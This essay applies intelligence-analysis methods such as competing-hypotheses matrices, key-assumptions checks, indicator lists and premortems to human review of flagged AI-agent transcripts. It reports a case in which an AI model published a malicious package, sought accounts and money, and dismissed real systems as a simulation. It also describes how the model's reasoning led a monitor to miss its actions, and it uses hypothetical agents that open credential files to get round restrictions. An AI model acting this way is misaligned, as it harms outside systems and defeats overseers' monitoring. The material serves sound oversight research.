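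This time the belief was that Hamas was fairly weak and that Israel had deterred it. As early as 2018, Israel learned of a Hamas plan to invade, but the Shin Bet, its domestic security agency, did not consider the plan a realistic threat, according to the agency's own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). Israel therefore already had a hint when officers obtained the written plan more than a year before the attack.

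Later evidence did not change the belief. Weeks before the attack, the signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, produced a report titled "Detailed End-to-End Raid Training". It described Hamas fighters practising the capture of a mock army post and planning to take 200 to 250 hostages. They took 251. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) reports that senior officers took the training as a sign of what Hamas wanted to do, but not of what it could do. That reading is odd because the purpose of such training is to build the ability to carry out a raid.

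Harding, a former CIA analyst, blames anchoring. Under the narrower definitions used in the experiments, the officers' behaviour looks more like confirmation bias, because they had the new evidence and interpreted it in a way that preserved their belief. They also relied on the border barrier and its sensors, which made an invasion seem harder than it was.

Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 failure, told Milshtein that many people inside military intelligence warned of war in 1973 and that Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Harding lists several warnings from junior soldiers and analysts before October 2023, so the mistaken view was probably less widely shared in the lower ranks than among senior officers.

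### Five signs in one night

In November 2026, Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, published details from the army's investigation that the military censor had just cleared. At least five signs reached military intelligence and the army's Southern Command during the night before the attack:

- Dozens of SIM cards became active across Gaza.
- Hamas rocket units made unusual movements.
- Hamas changed the deployment of its anti-tank forces.
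- Senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously.
- There was movement near a bunker of Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military chief, and Israeli intelligence detected him entering a tunnel that Hamas had prepared as an emergency shelter.

Officials assessed the signs one at a time and found an explanation for each. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post says that the Shin Bet took the SIM cards as a sign of another Hamas drill. Senior commanders were worried enough to schedule another call for 7:00 a.m., but the attack began at 6:29.

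Officials who assess signs separately can miss how likely an attack is. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 1,000, and that each sign is four times as likely before an attack as on another night. One sign raises the chance of an attack to 0.4%, which is easy to dismiss. Five independent signs together raise it to about 51%.

A large drill could produce all five signs, so they were not independent. If Hamas held ten such drills a year, and attacks remained as rare as before, an attack would follow the five signs only about 3.5% of the time. A drill would still be the best explanation, and on most nights the correct one. But 3.5% is nearly nine times the probability after a single sign, and high enough to justify waking soldiers and moving some of them closer to the fence.

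Deif's move to a shelter deserved particular attention because, like the Soviet evacuation in 1973, it fits an attack better than a drill, unless Hamas was also rehearsing how to protect its leaders. Eyal and Ben Kimon do not report how often these signs had appeared together on nights when no attack followed, so nobody outside the agencies can replace the invented numbers with real ones.

Israel's army and the Shin Bet have both investigated themselves and published findings. According to DW, one of the army's main findings was that Israeli intelligence had vastly underestimated Hamas for many years. Israel's State Comptroller has also issued reports, according to a July 2026 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post.

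The public account of who explained away which warning signs before the October 7 attack still comes mostly from the agencies that explained them away. Israel has not set up a state commission of inquiry, the type of body that investigated the 1973 war. Such a commission can compel witnesses to appear, and the president of the Supreme Court chooses its members. A bill to create one passed a preliminary vote by 65 to 50 on 25 November 2026 and needs three more readings (The Jerusalem Post, *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*). The commission would have a year to publish an interim report (Al-Monitor, *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*, 2026). On 4 December, Benjamin Netanyahu, who had long opposed a state inquiry, offered to accept one as part of a coalition deal if both sides agreed on the judge (i24NEWS, *Eisenkot aims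 to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry*, 2026).

### A false alarm over Iraq

A first explanation can also lead analysts to see a danger that does not exist. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found some old munitions, but no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

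The analysts started from Iraq's past. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had chemical weapons and a hidden nuclear programme that turned out to be more advanced than they had thought. The Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 both found that analysts had fitted new evidence to the assumption that Iraq still had the weapons. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the estimate linked to centrifuges for enriching uranium, although experts at the Department of Energy thought them better suited to artillery rockets. Satellite photographs seemed to show more activity at suspected chemical sites in 2002, but the United States had also started photographing the sites more often.

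Analysts reasonably started from Iraq's record, but they were wrong to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding weapons. If finding weapons and finding none both support the theory that Iraq had them, no search can test it. The presidential commission concluded that the analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof and wanted evidence that Iraq was unarmed.

In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi defector had fabricated information, but the October estimate still used the defector's reporting. The agency had not recalled the original reports, so poor record-keeping explains this at least as well as belief perseverance does.

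Urging analysts to be more suspicious might have helped Israel in 1973, but it would have made the Iraq estimate worse. A reviewer who has just caught one agent sabotaging code may likewise see sabotage in the next agent's deleted log file. Whether the favoured explanation is innocent or suspicious, it helps to ask how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were false.

### Anthropic's two readings of the same transcripts

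Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, a week after the company began searching its transcripts. The account treated Claude's attacks on real systems as closer to operational failure than to misbehaviour.

The July account already contained evidence against this reading. To win the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then needed an email account to register with PyPI, wanted a phone number to set up the account, and tried to obtain money for the number. Anthropic said that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. The company criticised the behaviour but kept its overall explanation.

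Anthropic also took some comfort from an internal research model that had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was a real company. It cautiously suggested that this was consistent with more advanced models responding better. But when Anthropic later reran the model from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

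When Anthropic withdrew the July reading in September, it attributed the thin early analysis to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, so haste contributed to that reading along with any bias.

In the most useful test for reviewers, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each command's output on its own and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. It then compared their answers with what the model had written during the incident. Anthropic did the same for the internal research model, but only for the stretch where its reasoning went back and forth on whether the internet was real.

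| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies judged the output real | 79% | 66% |
| Original reasoning treated it as real | 1% | 31% |
| Original reasoning treated it as simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Original reasoning called it ambiguous or took no position | 27% | 31% |

The copies were asked directly, while the original model mostly commented unprompted. That difference cannot explain most of the gap for Mythos 5, because the model took a position on about 73% of the outputs and nearly always chose "simulated".

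More seriously, the test has no control. Anthropic does not report how often the copies would call an output real when it came from a simulation. Security exercises are designed to look realistic, so some of the 79% may be because the copies tend to call anything realistic real. The test shows that context changed the reading, but it does not measure how accurate either reading was.

In a further experiment, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, around action 70. By action 250 it had fallen to about 15%, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger. This resembles confirmation bias in people, though the cause may differ.

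Anthropic's offline monitor, which accepted the model's explanation, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it could not. By contrast, the monitor would have flagged the internal research model's case, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote it down.

### A second reader who has not seen the explanation

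These results suggest having two people review a case separately. The first reads the full transcript, including the agent's reasoning, and records a verdict with the main reason for it. The second then judges the commands and their outputs without seeing the agent's reasoning, the monitor's explanation or the first person's verdict. If they disagree, they go through the evidence together before anyone closes the case.

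Software should select what the second reader sees, because a colleague will tend to choose extracts that fit a conclusion they have already reached. The second reader still needs factual background about the task, but this can be wrong too. A second reader who relied on Anthropic's statement that there was no internet connection would have started from the same mistake as the model, so network logs would have been a better source.

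Second readings take up a lot of reviewer time. The strict monitor in the earlier example sends reviewers six dangerous transcripts and 100 harmless ones a day, and misses four other dangerous ones. The team can do 100 readings a day, and each reader recognises 70% of the dangerous transcripts they open. The table assumes that a second reading takes as long as a first, that the two readers make independent mistakes, and that one correct verdict is enough to catch a case.

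| Arrangement | Readings a day | Dangerous transcripts caught, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One reader for each transcript | 100 | 4.0 |
| Two readers for each transcript | 100 | 2.6 |
| Double the staff, one reader for each transcript | 106 | 4.2 |
| Double the staff, with all spare time spent on second readings | 200 | 5.4 |

Reading everything twice is a mistake for the original team, because half of the queue would go unread, but second readings are the best use of the larger team's spare time. The gain shrinks if both readers miss the same cases, which seems likely when sabotage is well disguised. If the second reader recognises only 35% of the cases that the first one missed, the larger team catches 4.8 cases instead of 5.4.

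A small team could still reserve second readings for transcripts that were closed for doubtful reasons. In this example, 5.7% of unread flagged transcripts are dangerous, compared with about 1.8% of those a reader has already closed. A second reading is therefore more useful than a first reading of a new transcript only if the closed transcript is at least three times as likely to be dangerous as the average closed one. A good candidate is a transcript that someone closed because of an unchecked explanation, such as "this is only a simulation".

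There is some evidence that withholding context helps human experts. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but told them the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. Seeing the evidence only once it is clearer may help too. In 1964 Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter slowly brought blurred pictures into focus. People who started with a very blurred version were less likely to recognise the picture than people who joined later, even when both groups finished at the same focus.

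Neither experiment involved agent transcripts, and nobody appears to have tested the practice on people who review them. It is unknown how many more dangerous runs reviewers would catch without the agent's reasoning, how many more harmless runs they would flag, or how much longer each reading would take. In Anthropic's test, each copy of Mythos 5 also saw only a single output, while a person who reads hundreds of commands in order will start to form their own explanation.

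## How analysis of competing hypotheses works and what trials found

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the best-known procedure for keeping analysts from settling on their first explanation. Richards Heuer set it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He thought that analysts who look for evidence to support a favourite answer usually find plenty, but fail to notice that most of it fits other answers just as well.

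Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) spread after the intelligence failures over 9/11 and Iraq, when the US Congress required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques. A 2009 US government handbook called ACH highly effective for large amounts of data, but cited no evidence for this.

### The eight steps

Suppose an AI agent is fixing a bug in a company's payment software, and a monitor flags the run because the agent opened a file of credentials (passwords and keys to other systems). The agent may have been doing ordinary work, looking for a setting in a file that seemed relevant, or it may have been trying to get around a restriction. A reviewer following Heuer's procedure would take eight steps.

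1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Heuer warned against dropping an explanation merely because nothing supports it yet. Good deception, for example, leaves little evidence of itself.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but didn't. If the agent needed a password for its task, the transcript should show it using one.
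3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and ask whether the item is consistent with each explanation.
4. Delete evidence that does not help to separate the explanations, and reword or add explanations if necessary. The agent ran the project's tests afterwards, as it would have done in either case, so that row goes.
5. Count the evidence against each explanation, and provisionally favour the one with the least.
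6. Find the few items that drive the result and check them, ideally in the original records. Consider what would follow if one of them were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Heuer considered the matrix perhaps the most important part of the method because it shows how little of the evidence is diagnostic, meaning that it separates the explanations. In 1973, the Soviet evacuation was diagnostic but the Egyptian build-up was not. Heuer gave the example of an invented matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement on the question fitted every hypothesis, since he might say one thing and do another. An AI agent's written account of its own motives should often be treated as undiagnostic too.

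The counting rule in step 5 follows from this. Anyone can compile a long list of evidence that fits a favourite explanation, so Heuer gave such evidence little weight. Evidence that clearly contradicts an explanation is harder to find and can be enough to reject it. He compared this to how scientists try to refute hypotheses, and hoped it would counteract people's habit of seeking confirmation.

The comparison with science is a bit strained. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but "this agent was doing ordinary work" is a claim about a single case, and an odd action usually makes it less likely without ruling it out. Heuer knew that the count was rough, and told analysts to make the decision themselves instead of leaving it to the matrix.

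### The credentials file, by counting and by Bayes' rule

After deleting the row about the tests, the reviewer has three items left.

| Evidence | Ordinary work | Getting round a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps earlier, the system had refused the agent access to a database. | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Nothing in the task called for a password. | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The agent mentioned the file in its report to the user. | Consistent | Inconsistent |
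| Items against | 2 | 1 |

ACH therefore favours the explanation that the agent was trying to get round a restriction.

Bayes' rule uses the same evidence but starts from how common each explanation is. Suppose that in one of every 100 runs where an agent opens such a file, it is trying to get round a restriction. The prior odds are then 1 to 99. Each item of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing it if the agent was trying to get round a restriction, divided by the chance of seeing it during ordinary work. The percentages here are invented.

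| Evidence | Chance if getting round a restriction | Chance if ordinary work | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier refusal | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| No need for a password | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| File mentioned in the report | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

If the items are independent of one another under each explanation, the reviewer can multiply the ratios:

odds = (1 / 99) × 10 × 3 × 0.5 = 15 / 99

probability = 15 / (15 + 99) ≈ 13%

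At these rates, 10,000 runs in which an agent opens a credentials file would include 100 attempts to get round a restriction and 9,900 runs of ordinary work. All three items of evidence would appear in about 10 of the attempts and 63 of the ordinary runs. A reviewer who sees all three would therefore be looking at an attempt in about 10 of 73 cases. Ordinary work is still more than six times as likely as an attempt to get round a restriction, which is the explanation a reviewer using ACH would choose.

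The count goes wrong partly because it ignores the base rate. If half of such runs were attempts to get round a restriction, the same evidence would make the probability 94%, and if only one in 10,000 were, it would be 0.15%. The matrix would be the same in all three cases. A reviewer could add a row saying that such attempts are rare, since Heuer allowed assumptions as evidence, but one mark in a table cannot represent odds of 99 to 1, so the row would only produce a tie at two items each.

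The count also gives strong and weak evidence equal weight. Suppose a refusal came before the file was opened only 1.5 times as often in dangerous runs as in ordinary ones, instead of ten times as often. The probability would fall from 13% to about 2%, but the count would stay at two to one. Equal weighting can also hide a danger. If one item has a likelihood ratio of 100 and two others have ratios of 0.8 and 0.7, ACH favours ordinary work by two items to one, although the probability of an attempt to get round a restriction is 36%.

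Later versions of ACH let analysts mark evidence as highly inconsistent, which counts double, but analysts differ in when they use this mark. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, psychologists and decision researchers who have tested ACH, give an example in which three analysts agree that five items count weakly against explanation A and three count more strongly against B. All three give A a score of five. For B, the analyst who uses the double mark most freely gives a score of six, another gives five, and the most sparing gives three. Because ACH favors the explanation with the lower score, the first analyst ranks A ahead, the second ranks the two equally, and the third ranks B ahead.

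As an optional remedy for this, Heuer suggested replacing the marks with the probability of seeing each item of evidence if the explanation is true. The second table lists these probabilities, so a reviewer who uses them needs only the base rate to apply Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule also has a weakness here, because the calculation assumes that the two items of evidence are independent. After a refusal, agents may often look at files unrelated to their task, whatever their purpose. If the second item adds no information once the reviewer knows about the first, its ratio of 3 should be left out, and the probability is about 5%. ACH has the same problem because it counts overlapping items separately.

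A probability of 13% can still justify escalation. Let p be the probability that the case is dangerous, L the loss that a timely escalation would prevent, and C the cost of a false one. Escalating is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Here L has to be more than 6.6 times C. If an engineer needs an hour to check a false alarm, escalation is worthwhile when acting on a true alarm saves more than 6.6 hours of work. Replacing stolen passwords across a company and finding out what the agent did with them could easily take days.

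ACH and Bayes' rule would thus lead to the same action in this case, but to different messages from the reviewer. At a probability of 13%, it is wrong to report that "the agent was probably getting round a restriction", and a responder who hears that eight times and finds about one real case will start to discount the reviewer's warnings. The message "probably harmless, but one chance in eight of something serious" is accurate and still gives the responder a reason to act.

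### The trial with fifty British analysts

The most informative test of ACH is a randomised trial with 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation. Two papers report this one trial. According to a footnote in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), the same analysts did a written task and then filled in a questionnaire. That paper analyses the written work, and Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) analyse the questionnaire.

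The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them took their organisation's half-day ACH course before the task and had to use the method. The others took the course afterwards and worked however they liked. Both groups judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe (such as speaking a certain language or having a job), and which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' rule makes the Conda tribe the most likely, with a probability of 46%.

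| | ACH | No technique |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between a clue's rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Final conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

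Neither group did well. Random numbers would have produced an average error of 33 points, and the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The ACH group's larger errors and sums could be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that ACH did not help than that it did harm. ACH's effect on the use of base rates is clearer. The method gives analysts nowhere to enter the tribes' sizes, and most analysts who learned it ignored them.

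ACH's one real benefit was that the analysts who used it were much better at recognising which clues were useful, which is what Heuer wanted the matrix to achieve. But among them, those who judged the clues' usefulness well were hardly more accurate about the tribes than those who judged it badly. In the untrained group, better judges of the clues were also more accurate about the tribes. Mandel and colleagues speculate that working across the rows draws attention to each clue, and that the counting rule then combines the clues badly. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

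### What other experiments add

Heuer designed ACH to reduce confirmation bias, and several experiments have measured that bias instead of accuracy. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found less bias among ACH users with no analytic experience, but no improvement among experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. The experiment had only 24 participants. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* lists a 2004 study by the research organisation MITRE with the same result. The two studies share an author, so they may well be the same experiment.

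Larger tests have been less favourable. In 2020 Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH did no better than students who had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups looked mainly for evidence that could clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

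Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, produced the main early result in favour of structured hypothesis testing when he compared it with less formal approaches among military analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found significant advantages, but according to the list of earlier trials, accuracy improved markedly in only one of his two experiments.

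One experiment counts against having reviewers replace ACH with Bayes' rule. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that takes people through Bayes' rule in stages, and neither made them more accurate. The ACH users also treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap obvious. Presentation may matter, because an earlier study by Mandel found that brief training with diagrams showing counts of whole cases made analysts' choices agree more often with their own probabilities. This is a reason to think in counts, such as 10 runs out of 73, although choices that match an analyst's own probabilities can still be wrong.

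Other research questions whether analysts should follow steps in a fixed order. In 2020 Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues compared three groups of American graduates working on fictional intelligence problems in a web application. One group had no technique, another followed a set sequence of steps, and the third used TRACE, which lets people move between tasks as they choose. The TRACE group produced the best reasoning. This is only indirect evidence about ACH because, unlike ACH, the fixed sequence had no matrix and counted supporting evidence when ranking hypotheses. The study also measured the quality of the written reasoning, not whether the conclusions were true, and the researchers were testing a method they had developed.

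Even the layout of the matrix may be a poor choice. In one of a pair of studies published in *Cognitive Research* in 2024, 161 staff and students at a British university saw 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each of two hypotheses. When the hypotheses were in columns, as in Heuer's layout, most people chose the answer that follows from counting only supporting evidence. So did most people who read the same information as text. When the hypotheses were in rows, most chose the answer that follows from taking contrary evidence into account. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but most participants were young women with no experience of analysis, and nobody has repeated the test with professionals.

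The other study gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, nearly everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer, compared with three of the nine people who used only contrary evidence. The comparison is weak because that second group was so small. More importantly, few participants had the bias that ACH is supposed to cure, at least on short written problems in which they had no earlier opinion to defend.

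John Wilcox and Mandel reviewed the research on ACH and found seven articles describing six experiments. They concluded that the method has little or no benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might be useful, and advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel worked on several of these experiments, so the review is not an independent check on them. But results from Whitesmith and from Maegherman and colleagues, all outside his group, support the same conclusion.

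### The replies from defenders of ACH

A defender of ACH can object that half a day is too short to learn the method, and that the trials tested a method hardly anyone uses properly. The British trial gives this objection some support, because only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count just the inconsistent evidence, while most added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues also cite a study in which US army intelligence officers resisted using ACH after repeated instructions, and note that a British defence handbook teaches a scoring system quite different from Heuer's.

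The published figures show what would have happened if the analysts had followed the rule. Suppose an analyst counts a clue against a tribe whenever fewer than half of its members share the man's answer. That gives five clues against each of Acanda, Bango and Conda, and seven against Dengo. The first three tie, and Dengo comes last even though it is really the second most likely tribe. If the analyst counts a clue twice when only 10% of a tribe share the answer, and deletes two clues that count against every tribe, Conda wins. So a more careful analyst could have found the right tribe with ACH, but only by making choices that the method leaves open.

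Longer training in ACH would not have stopped analysts from neglecting base rates either. An analyst who interpreted all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the sizes of the tribes would have rated Acanda, the smallest tribe, as slightly more likely than Conda.

ACH also gave no advantage in a study that tried to meet another common objection, that the tasks are artificial because real analysts do not get exact percentages, reliable facts or a complete list of hypotheses. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely", and some of it came from informants of varying reliability. Participants who used ACH also tended to see neutral evidence as favouring whichever explanation it mentioned. For example, a claim that there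 is a 50% chance that a suspect is a gang member should not count in favour of either hypothesis.

This answers the complaint about exact numbers, but not the whole objection. The participants were members of the public, and the study measured whether their judgements were consistent with one another, because the cases had no known answers. More importantly, they were given both hypotheses, just as the British analysts were given their four tribes. The Israeli analysts of 1973 went wrong because they did not take the possibility of a limited war seriously. These experiments could not have detected whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise overlook. A study of 27 junior engineers did count hypotheses, and found that ACH had no consistent advantage over two other techniques.

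Mandel, Dhami and their colleagues argue that a method which fails on easy problems is unlikely to succeed on hard ones. Their argument is plausible for combining evidence but less so for keeping track of it, because an investigator with 300 events from 40 transcripts may need a matrix even if a person can remember 12 facts on one page without one.

Heuer argued in 2009 for assessing the quality of the analysis rather than its accuracy, because intelligence judgements are probabilities and circumstances change. A related defence of ACH is that it leaves a record others can check. According to RAND, American agencies promote structured techniques partly because they make intelligence more transparent to its readers.

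The British trial gives mixed support to this defence. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so their records were a poor guide to how they had decided. Only one of them applied the ratings consistently from one item to the next. However, the researchers could check conclusions against written working for all 25 ACH users but only 16 of the 25 untrained analysts, because the others had not written down enough. A supervisor can at least ask about a contradiction that is visible on paper. The value of the record is probably the best argument for ACH, though it supports writing down the evidence and the alternatives more than it supports counting minuses.

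### When a reviewer should spend time on it

For routine flags, reviewers' time is better spent reading more transcripts than building an ACH matrix. Suppose a full matrix takes an hour, as long as reading six transcripts. In the earlier example, 5.7% of the strict monitor's flags are dangerous and reviewers recognise 70% of the dangerous ones they read, so six readings catch 0.24 dangerous transcripts on average. The credentials case has a 13% chance of being dangerous, so an hour of ACH on it would catch at most 0.13 on average, even if the reviewer would otherwise have been sure to miss the danger. While other flags are waiting, the reviewer should move on to them. A 13% chance is also already enough reason to escalate, so more analysis would mainly delay the response.

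ACH makes more sense for investigating what an agent was doing after someone has stopped it. Anthropic's investigation of the Mythos 5 incident was a case of this kind. The company had time, the decision mattered, and the possible explanations (the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, used that as a convenient excuse, or didn't care whether the systems were real) had different implications for retraining. A matrix could have shown early on that the model's talk of a simulation fitted all three. It could also help colleagues who disagree find the evidence they rate differently, although there is little evidence yet that ACH improves group work.

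Before closing a doubtful flag, a reviewer could use the most helpful parts of ACH in two or three minutes. They would write down the most plausible rival explanation, find the evidence that best separates the two explanations, and estimate how many times more likely that evidence is under one than the other. Then they would multiply that ratio by the base rate, which ACH omits. Nobody has tested this short version, and the poor results of the staged Bayesian method are a reason to try the short version on old cases first.

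### Language models and the matrix

A language model could fill in a matrix much faster than a person, and *GroundWork* (2026) describes a system that does this. In one scenario, an analyst writes two competing five-year judgements, and the system finds relevant evidence in a collection of documents and rates how each piece bears on both judgements. The matrix helps the analyst see that the answer depends on how quickly domestic or allied companies can expand their processing and magnet manufacturing to reduce dependence on China. The evaluation consists of scenarios from intelligence, law and medicine, and expert comments. It does not measure whether using the matrix makes people's conclusions more accurate.

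*Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models come up with hypotheses, lists ACH among its analytic techniques. But no published trial appears to compare reviewers who have a machine-filled matrix with reviewers without one.

The calculation for routine flags would change if a model filled in the matrix and the reviewer needed only ten minutes to check it. In that time the reviewer could otherwise read one more transcript, and so catch 0.04 dangerous cases on average. To be worthwhile in the credentials case, the matrix would then have to raise the chance of recognising real danger by about 30 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from a method that has shown no gain in accuracy when people use it themselves.

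A model may also fill the cells with its own mistakes. Anthropic's offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation, so the monitor would probably have marked many commands as consistent with that claim. The reviewer would then see a long column of agreement that came from a single error. As with a monitor's score, the reviewer would be safer rating the most important rows before seeing the model's answers.

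## Other structured techniques and the pooling of judgements

ACH is one of dozens of structured techniques, and some of the others take minutes instead of an hour. Review teams often have to decide whether to let a long run continue after an odd flag, and four of the other techniques suit that decision.

Suppose an agent is 30 hours into a 72-hour test of how well it finds software flaws. It should be in a closed network, but the monitor has flagged a reply from an address that nobody recognises. The reviewer thinks the address probably belongs to another test machine. Stopping the run would waste 30 hours of computing. If the run continues, the agent could attack a real company, as Claude models did in the incidents Anthropic investigated.

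### The key assumptions check

A key assumptions check targets premises that people rely on without noticing. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 US government handbook, gives four steps. Analysts write down their current conclusion, list everything that must be true for it to hold, challenge each item, and keep only the assumptions that the conclusion needs. The handbook's example is the Washington sniper case of 2002, in which investigators narrowed the suspect profile too early. Many people expected a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were a Black man and a Black teenager in a blue car.

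The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (third edition, 2021) suggests asking, at the third step, what evidence supports the assumption, whether it could have been true in the past but not now, and what would make it false. The handbook also notes that phrases such as "typically" and "experience has shown" often mark an unstated assumption.

In the example, the reviewer's conclusion depends on three assumptions: the network has no route to the outside, the address belongs to a test machine, and somebody can stop the agent quickly. The reviewer can check the first within minutes using network logs. Assumptions about computers are often easier to check than assumptions about people. Israeli analysts in 1973 could not have learned from any log what Sadat was prepared to do without new aircraft.

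Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for the whole exercise. Handbooks seldom give times, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) says that a similar exercise, restating the question, takes five to ten minutes with practice. It adds that beginners tend to think the exercise takes too long.

The assumptions check is easy to do badly, by listing assumptions without questioning them. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that many papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US agencies, opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. There seems to be no trial showing that the check makes conclusions more accurate.

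### Indicators fixed in advance

An indicator list names the observable events that would show a situation is changing, and the team writes it before any of them happens. The Defense Intelligence Agency notes that an analyst who follows one subject for a long time can miss the significance of small changes, and the list guards against this. It also makes each sign harder to explain away when it appears.

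For the test run, the list might include a reply from outside the network, a login with a password that nobody issued, and a deleted log. If the team had agreed beforehand to pause the run when an unrecognised address appeared, the reviewer at hour 30 would not have to weigh the computing time wasted by a pause against a vague worry.

The *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012) by Pherson Associates, a company that trains analysts, defines an event's indicators as a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together without the event. This definition controls false alarms but does not cover the hit rate. Suppose a list has six indicators, each of which appears independently in half of dangerous runs and 2% of harmless ones.

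| The team stops a run after | Dangerous runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator | 98% | 11% |
| Any two | 89% | 0.6% |
| Any three | 66% | 0.02% |
| All six | 1.6% | Almost none |

The full set fits the definition perfectly but misses nearly everything. Real indicators overlap, so a team should measure its own rates from stored transcripts.

A US Army manual, *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), tells analysts to favour the scenario with the most changed indicators, which shares ACH's flaw of giving strong and weak evidence equal weight. Its advice not to rely on a single indicator is sensible for troop movements, but an AI agent's confirmed login to another company's server is enough on its own to justify stopping the agent.

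Indicators are useful only if they are specific. Some of the papers RAND reviewed used indicators so general that they would probably be hard to detect or measure. "The agent behaves suspiciously" is also too general, but software can check for "the agent connects to an address that is not on the approved list". Writing a good list of indicators for one kind of test might take a few hours. After that, the list needs little reviewer time beyond occasional updates, since indicators go out of date, particularly when a new model finds new ways to misbehave.

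### The premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it to counter overconfidence and people's reluctance to criticise a plan their colleagues like. McChrystal Group's *Asking What If and Five Other Lessons in Red Teaming* recommends it based on experience in US special operations, but gives no trial data.

Three reviewers could imagine that it is next week and the agent has broken into a hospital's computers. Each would spend five minutes alone writing down how it happened. One might write that the test network had a route to the internet, and another that the night shift had no authority to stop a run. They would then read out their reasons and decide which to guard against. Writing alone first is important because people produce more ideas separately than the same number do in a group, as Michael Diehl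 and Wolfgang Stroebe found in experiments going back to 1987.

Some evidence supports the basic idea. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it had definitely happened. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked students to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than listing its pros and cons did. But lower confidence is useful only if people were overconfident in the plan, and neither experiment tested whether people identified the problems that would actually occur.

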